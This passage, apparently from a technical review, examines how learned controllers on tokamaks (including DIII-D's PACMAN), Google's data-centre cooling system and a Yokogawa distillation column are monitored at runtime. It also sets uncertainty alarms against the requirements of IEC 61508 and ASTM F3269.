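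The policy network has an extra output that could serve as a monitor. It was trained to estimate the shape error from the same incomplete sensor data that the policy receives. On recordings of real shots, it located points on the plasma's boundary to within 1.2 to 1.4 centimetres of the conventional reconstruction. Comparing this output with the reconstruction during a shot would test the policy's internal representation of the plasma against a method with different assumptions, which is more informative than comparing several networks trained in one simulator. The team used the output for analysis, not as an alarm.

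### What monitored the tokamak controllers

The tokamak experiments show that learned controllers can transfer from a simulator to a dangerous, fast-changing machine, but they provide almost no evidence about uncertainty alarms.

On the Swiss tokamak, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the learned policy at a preset time. The policy's network could compute a standard deviation for every action. To save time, the team removed this computation from the version that ran on the machine, so a monitor could not have used the policy variance even if it had been a good signal.

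Subbotin and colleagues used SAC, but the network they describe has 18 outputs for 18 coils, which suggests that they too kept only the means. Their main protection was a separate conventional control loop that could correct the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second. Its commands were added to those of the learned policy, which ran 4,000 times a second. In one shot, they switched the conventional loop off after three seconds, and control remained as good as before. They also tested their policies at the end of shots that served other experiments, which limited what a failure could disrupt.

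The critics in these systems could not have run on DIII-D as they were, because they need inputs that only a simulator has. Subbotin and colleagues gave the critic information such as the exact plasma boundary and noise-free sensor readings because this makes training more stable. Sorokin and colleagues did the same and trained an ensemble of critics, which they left out when they installed the policy. An engineer who wants to use critic disagreement as an alarm would have to train a second set of critics on real-time measurements alone.

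Sorokin and colleagues present it as an advantage that their system needs no backup controller or switching logic, since one policy handles any set of missing sensors. Before each shot, engineers inspect the sensors and fix the list of those to ignore. The list also stayed the same within each run during training, and the team leaves failures during a shot to future work. Such a failure would be harder to handle because nobody would have told the system to ignore the bad signal.

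Learned uncertainty played a part only before the shot. Wang and colleagues optimised their rampdown plans against many possible starting conditions and plasma behaviours, then programmed the plans into the ordinary control system by hand. They argue that this offline use suits safety-critical machines better than giving a learned policy direct control. On the last day, all four shots ended below the target current, including two run at a current 20% higher than in any comparable rampdown on record. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues trained an ensemble of plasma models on resampled data from past DIII-D shots. They used the ensemble's uncertainty to make the training simulator more varied, and the learned policy controlled the plasma's rotation in its first shots.

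### PACMAN's checks and its instability forecast

The most complete account of runtime protection is *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025), from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. It describes PACMAN, software that runs learned models and controllers on the DIII-D tokamak. In one of PACMAN's five published experiments, a reinforcement learning policy had full control of the heating power, within hard-coded limits.

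PACMAN has three layers of checks, none of which measures a network's uncertainty. The first looks for faulty inputs, such as a measurement that is too old, a temperature that is not above zero, or a plasma reconstruction that failed to converge. If an essential input fails, the controller that depends on it issues no command. In the second layer, if two controllers send different commands to the same actuator, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. The third keeps every command between a minimum and a maximum.

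These checks are fast and easy to verify, but they would pass a sensor with a small constant offset. Their response can also be dangerous. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing is sometimes worse than a bad action, and suggest a planned shutdown of the plasma as a future default. In the scalar plant, for example, if a monitor responds to an alarm at x = 0.5 by sending u = 0, even the healthy plant leaves its recoverable set after 13 steps.

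PACMAN also runs a trained network that estimates the probability that a tearing mode will occur within a chosen time. A tearing mode is an instability that breaks up the nested magnetic surfaces holding the plasma. When the probability rises above 10%, the first of the machine's microwave heaters turns from its normal task to the place where the mode would form. A second heater joins it above 20%, and more join at higher probabilities. The threshold can be low because a false alarm diverts one heater rather than ending the shot.

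According to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), the forecast comes about 200 milliseconds before the tearing mode. Rothstein and colleagues put the delay between changing the mirror angle and affecting the plasma at 100 milliseconds, and the prediction runs in less than one millisecond. This leaves about half of the warning time for filtering the signal and suppressing the mode. Premise 5 requires this kind of timing evidence, but the evidence here covers only a trained stability forecast, not disagreement or policy variance.

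Such a forecast covers only the instability its model was trained to predict. The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) describes an earlier DIII-D controller that used reinforcement learning to steer the plasma away from tearing modes. It used a limited set of measurements to avoid that one type of instability (Princeton Engineering, 2024). PACMAN is too slow for the fastest vertical instabilities, which can end a shot in less than a millisecond.

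Easy installation also complicates calibration. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) quotes Rothstein as saying that the first model took months to install and the second took a couple of days, so a team could retrain a model and install the new version the following week. A team that monitored disagreement would need a new threshold for every version, and a week of shots may not include enough normal runs to set one.

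### Data-centre cooling and a chemical plant

Google's data centre cooling system is the clearest industrial case in which a model's confidence affected control. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced a version that no longer needed people to carry out its recommendations. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* describes the cycle. Every five minutes, neural networks receive data from hundreds of sensors and predict how different actions would change energy use. The system checks the chosen action against safety rules, and the data centre checks it again before carrying it out.

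IT Brief New Zealand reports that the system also estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards actions in which it has low confidence. Any action it chooses from the rest must satisfy safety limits set by the operators, who can end AI control at any time. These are three of the system's eight safety mechanisms.

Unlike the alarm in Premises 1 to 5, the confidence estimate here helps the system compare actions it has not yet taken, so a low value leads to a more familiar action instead of a handover. Disagreement works well for this because an unusual action is itself an unusual input. But confidence might not fall if a pump wore out while the sensor readings still looked normal. The accounts of the system do not report how often low confidence was justified, and with eight mechanisms at work, a good safety record could not be credited to any one of them.

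Cooling also gives people more time to intervene than fusion does. With five minutes between decisions, a person can read an alarm and take over. According to gHale, Rothstein puts the response time of a focused human operator at a few seconds, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in 20 milliseconds.

Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, had a reinforcement learning controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022. Such a long run is good evidence that the controller can do the job, but weaker evidence that it is safe. Even with no failures in 35 days, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 8% a day. And without failures, nobody can measure how many a monitor would miss.

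### What safety standards ask of a monitor

Industrial plants already have rules for equipment that detects danger and responds to it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades each safety function from level 1 to level 4. If a plant needs the function no more than once a year, level 1 requires an average probability of failure on demand below 10%, and each higher level divides this limit by ten. The limit applies to the whole chain, from the sensor through the decision to the final actuator.

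An uncertainty monitor would have difficulty meeting these figures. Zhang's power-network monitor, with thresholds set to miss 10% or 20% of critical states, would not reach level 1 even with a perfect fallback. Showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take at least 299 representative failures, and the monitor would have to catch every one in time.

A good test result would still not be enough. The standard treats software errors as design faults, which engineers must prevent through controlled specification, development and verification. Several networks that learned the same simulator's mistake share a design fault, so they do not provide the redundancy that independent sensors would.

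ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers aircraft functions that are too complex to verify by the usual methods. It follows the same idea as Simplex. The complex function can be a neural network, but engineers have to verify the monitor and the recovery function. If disagreement between networks triggers the switch to the recovery function, engineers have to verify those networks too.
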